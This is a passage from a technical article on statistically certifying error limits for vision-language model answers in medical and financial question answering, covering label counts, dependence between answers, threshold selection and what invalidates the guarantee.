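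In the medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 100 thresholds with $\delta = 0.05$. The thresholds that passed exceeded 20% error on the test questions in 1 of 210 cases, where the error was 20.3%, compared with 409 of 778 cases for tuning. Both counts leave out the cases in which the method found no threshold. Learn-then-Test found one far less often than tuning did, and much of its safety comes from accepting nothing when the evidence is weak.

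### How many answers it takes

The arithmetic is simplest for one model with no observed errors. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ accepted answers are all correct is $(1-r)^n$. To certify a limit $\alpha$ at a single threshold, this chance must be at most 5% when $r = \alpha$:

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 20% limit, this gives 13.4, so the hospital needs 14 accepted answers without an error. With 100 candidate thresholds, 0.0005 replaces 0.05.

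| Error limit | One threshold | 100 thresholds | 100 thresholds, medical study's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 | 82 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 168 |

The last column is higher because Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the Bentkus bound. For right-or-wrong answers, this bound equals the exact bound with the failure chance divided by a further $e \approx 2.718$. They also required at least 30 accepted answers.

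These counts include only accepted answers. If a threshold accepts one answer in ten, finding 149 accepted answers takes about 1,490 labelled questions.

Real scores let some errors through, which raises the number of labels needed. With 100 accepted answers and 100 candidate thresholds, the exact bound certifies a 20% limit only if at most 7 answers are wrong. With 1,000 accepted answers, the observed error rate can reach about 16%. More labels therefore allow a lower threshold even if the score does not improve.

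Testing fewer thresholds also helps. Xu and colleagues could certify 14% of the claims at a 5% limit when they tested 17 thresholds, but only 4% with the same score when they corrected for 119 tests. At a 10% limit, the extra correction made no difference.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The user tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, each with the full 5% failure chance, and stops at the first one that fails. Fourteen error-free answers are then enough for a 20% limit. But if the first threshold accepts 14 answers and one is wrong, the procedure stops and certifies nothing, even if the next hundred answers are all correct. Bonferroni is therefore safer for a head that gives its highest scores to a few wrong answers.

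Other shortcuts can fail because the error rate does not always rise as the threshold falls. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show this for a published rule called LEC in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. For a 20% limit, LEC subtracts 0.2 for each correct answer accepted and adds 0.8 for each wrong one, then picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. In a case they constructed with 25 labelled answers, the rule's exact error rate is 20.8%, which exceeds the limit.

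The violation is small, but it disproves the guarantee. Wang and colleagues' own replacement is conservative. In tests on text-only models, it kept fewer answers than Learn-then-Test in 51 of 60 comparisons, although the two methods use their labels differently and give different kinds of guarantee.

### Five models are not five observations

The binomial bound assumes that the labelled answers are independent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report pooled results, with one threshold for all five LVLMs. The assumption fails for these results because several models are likely to get the same question wrong if the scan is blurred or the question is ambiguous.

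In the extreme case, the five models are always right or wrong together, so seven questions produce 35 accepted answers but only seven independent observations. If all 35 answers are correct and are treated as independent, the exact bound appears to certify an error rate of at most 20%, even after correcting for 100 thresholds. But with a true error rate of 20%, the chance that the models answer all seven questions correctly is $0.8^7$, or 21%, far above the 0.05% that the correction allows.

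The researchers therefore treat each question as one observation. If a threshold accepts $N_q$ of the answers to question $q$ and $A_q$ of them are wrong, the question's loss is $A_q/N_q$. The pooled error rate is the average loss over $Q$, the set of questions with at least one accepted answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{A_q}{N_q}$$

Because the losses can be fractions, the binomial bound no longer applies, so the researchers use a bound that works for averages of any numbers between 0 and 1.

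For BICR on SLAKE with a 20% error limit, counting each answer separately appeared to certify 26.9% of the answers, while counting by question certified 6.0%. On the test half, the error rate was 20.9% with the threshold from the separate count and 9.1% with the threshold from the count by question. The 0.9-point excess over the limit could be chance, so the main reason to count by question is that the answers are dependent.

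Questions about the same image can also depend on each other. SLAKE has an average of 11.6 questions for each of its 180 images, and every SLAKE image in the study's test half also appears in the calibration half. The study's main guarantees for SLAKE therefore cover new questions about images the hospital has already labelled. A guarantee for new images has to treat each image, rather than each question, as the unit, and BICR trained on GQA then certifies nothing on SLAKE. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using only one claim per image.

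### What labels buy in medicine

Certified coverage is the share of test answers that a certified threshold accepts, or zero if no threshold is certified. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first used half of each dataset to set thresholds for nine estimators that had not been trained on medical data. At a 20% limit, the best pooled coverage was 11.5% on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and zero on PATH-VQA.

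AUROC and ECE did not predict these results well, because certification depends on how many errors there are among the highest-scoring answers. BICR and token entropy ranked GMAI-MMBench answers about equally well, but BICR certified 2.1% of them and token entropy 7.1%. On SLAKE, InternalInspector was the best calibrated but certified fewer answers than token entropy.

A hospital with a fixed number of labels can use all of them to set the threshold, or use some to retrain the head. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the first option with an even split, in which they trained a new head for each LVLM on half of the questions and set the threshold on the other half. With 1,000 SLAKE questions and a 20% limit, BICR's pooled certified coverage was 6.8% with the threshold alone and 37.6% with the split. InternalInspector's rose from 7.7% to 18.4%.

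Part of BICR's gain comes from making scores comparable between models, which matters when they share a threshold. Using the training half only to fit Platt scaling for each model raised pooled coverage from 1.2% to 15.0%, with the same 500 questions used to set the threshold. The further rise to 37.6% must come from the new head's better ranking within models.

The other two datasets needed more labels. Retraining BICR with 2,500 labeled questions raised pooled coverage from 0.4% to 9.3% on GMAI-MMBench and from 0% to 11.4% on PATH-VQA. A classifier that combined the question text with the GQA-trained head's score certified nothing on GMAI-MMBench and only 1.0% on PATH-VQA.

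A hospital will normally use one model, and the best way to use its labels depends on that model and the number of labels. The table gives BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE at a 20% limit, first with all labels used to set the threshold and then with half used for retraining. Each figure is an average over five samples of labelled questions, counting samples with no certified threshold as zero.

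| Model | 250 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 3.6% / 11.3% | 5.7% / 43.0% | 30.5% / 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% / 0% | 48.7% / 5.1% | 54.1% / 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.4% / 0% | 15.0% / 18.9% | 38.2% / 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4.2% | 4.4% / 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With 500 labeled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B does far better when the researchers use all of them to set the threshold (48.7%) than when they use half to retrain the head (5.1%). Its GQA-trained head already ranks SLAKE answers well enough, so the labels mainly serve to prove that a threshold is safe. Splitting them leaves only 250 questions for that proof. It also replaces a head trained on 20,000 answers with one trained on 200, because the researchers hold back a fifth of the training half to decide when to stop training. InternVL3.5-14B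 gains from retraining at every size in the table.

The best split between retraining and setting the threshold depended on the number of questions. With 500 SLAKE questions, using a quarter of them to retrain BICR gave a pooled coverage of 14.5% and certified a threshold in four of the five samples, while an even split gave 9.8% and certified a threshold in only two samples. With 1,000 questions, the even split was best.

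The samples of 1,000 questions overlap heavily because the SLAKE calibration half contains only 1,047. Success in all five samples is therefore weak evidence of success with a new set of labels.

A hospital could set a threshold both ways and keep the one that accepts more answers, but it must then correct for both searches. With 100 thresholds in each, it would divide the 5% by 200 instead of 100. Under the exact bound, the larger divisor raises the minimum number of error-free answers for a 20% limit only from 35 to 38.

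### Why strict limits fail

At a 10% limit, no pooled threshold passed with either use of the labels, except in one sample with an uneven split. Some single models did better on SLAKE. InternVL3.5-14B reached an average certified coverage of 26.9% with BICR retrained, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with the threshold alone. At a 5% limit, certified coverage was zero for every method in all 462 combinations of model, dataset, estimator and number of labels.

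The model's accuracy alone does not explain this. Accuracy does set a ceiling, because even a perfect score runs out of correct answers. If a model has an error rate $\mu$ above the limit, any valid rule has to decline at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the answers, as Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. InternVL3.5-14B is wrong on 27.7% of SLAKE questions, so at a 5% limit it must decline at least 24%. A perfect score could therefore accept 76% of its answers, while the tested scores certified none.

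A shortage of labels is part of the problem on SLAKE, where 168 error-free answers would be about a sixth of the calibration half. On GMAI-MMBench, 168 is only 1.5% of the 10,878 questions in the calibration half, so the top few percent of answers ranked by each score must have contained too many errors. More labels for setting the threshold would not fix that.

A 5% limit is achievable on easier tasks. Xu and colleagues certified 14% of their claims about objects in photographs at that limit, although they allowed a 10% chance of failure instead of 5%. Letting the system zoom in on parts of the image when a score was borderline raised certified coverage from 23% to 32% at a 10% limit and from 28% to 42% at a 20% limit. At a 5% limit, coverage fell to 6%, because the system had to correct for many more combinations of settings. Zooming in may therefore be a useful alternative to collecting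 more labels, except under the strictest limits.

### Accepted shares in finance

In their finance study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the largest share of answers they could accept using each score while staying within an error limit. They chose each threshold on the same answers they used to measure the error rate, so these shares are not certified and only show what a threshold could have achieved in hindsight.

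The table gives the shares on FinChart-Bench at a 20% limit. The last row uses one threshold for all five models.

| Model | Accuracy | P(True) | InternalInspector | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5% | 72.0% | 94.4% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.2% | 72.7% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.5% | 59.8% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 37.6% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
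| One threshold for all | 60.8% | 38.7% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

InternalInspector could accept 94.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers when that model had its own threshold, but only 1.0% when all five models shared one. A shared threshold low enough to accept Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers also accepts wrong answers from weaker models. With a separate threshold for each model, InternalInspector could accept an average of about 36% of the answers. Sharing a threshold lowers the percentage P(True) could accept much less, from about 41% to 38.7%, so its scores must be more comparable between models.

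The 20% error limit is fairly easy to meet here, because Qwen3-VL-8B is wrong on only 23.5% of these questions. InternalInspector accepts 94.4% of the answers and rejects 5.6%, and about four fifths of the rejected answers are wrong. Its result at a 5% limit is stronger, since it could still accept 49.6% of the answers.

That result is unusual. At a 5% limit, none of the three scores could accept more than 10.5% of any model's answers on FinMME or the English MME-Finance questions. They could accept no answers on the Chinese questions.

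A trained head also has to beat the probabilities that the model already provides. On FinChart-Bench, a threshold on the model's own answer probabilities could accept 39.2% of the pooled answers at a 20% limit, more than with any of the seven estimators. On harder questions, some estimators beat the answer probabilities. BICR accepted 8.7 percentage points more answers on FinMME, and P(True) accepted 17.2 points more on English MME-Finance.

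The shares would probably be lower with certified thresholds. In the medical study, moving from a tuned threshold to a certified one reduced BICR's coverage on SLAKE from 54.7% to 32.2% for InternVL3.5-14B, and from 23.0% to 4.5% for DeepSeek-VL2. The larger finance datasets would reduce this loss for scores that separate right from wrong answers well.

### What voids the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. A change in the mix of questions can break it. Suppose the accepted answers have an error rate of 5% on yes/no questions and 35% on open ones. If a third of the accepted answers are to open questions, the overall error rate is 15%. If that share rises to two thirds, the error rate rises to 25%, even though the model and the head haven't changed.

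Kotte tested how thresholds transferred to new datasets, using text-only models whose overall error rates on those datasets were above the limit. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A hospital therefore needs new labels and a new threshold when its scanner, its patients or the way its staff phrase questions change.

Changing the score also voids the guarantee. Xu and colleagues set a threshold on scores from the full image, then let the system raise a score by zooming in but kept the same threshold. The error rate exceeded the limit on all 300 splits. When they set the threshold on the scores after zooming, the guarantee held again. The same reasoning applies to a new version of the LVLM, a different prompt or a retrained head.

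Biased labels are harder to notice, because the guarantee limits only the errors that the grader counts. The GPT-5-mini judge in the medical study is slightly strict, which makes the guarantee more cautious and lowers certified coverage. A lenient judge is more dangerous, because if it misses a quarter of the errors, a certified limit of 20% allows a true error rate of almost 27%. Gemini 3 Flash graded 200 of the medical answers and disagreed with a non-expert on 16 of them, accepting 15 that the non-expert had rejected.

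A valid guarantee covers only the average error rate across all accepted answers. In the example with a 15% overall error rate, a doctor who asks only open questions would find 35% of the accepted answers wrong. A hospital that needs the limit to hold for each type of question has to certify each type separately, with enough labels for each.
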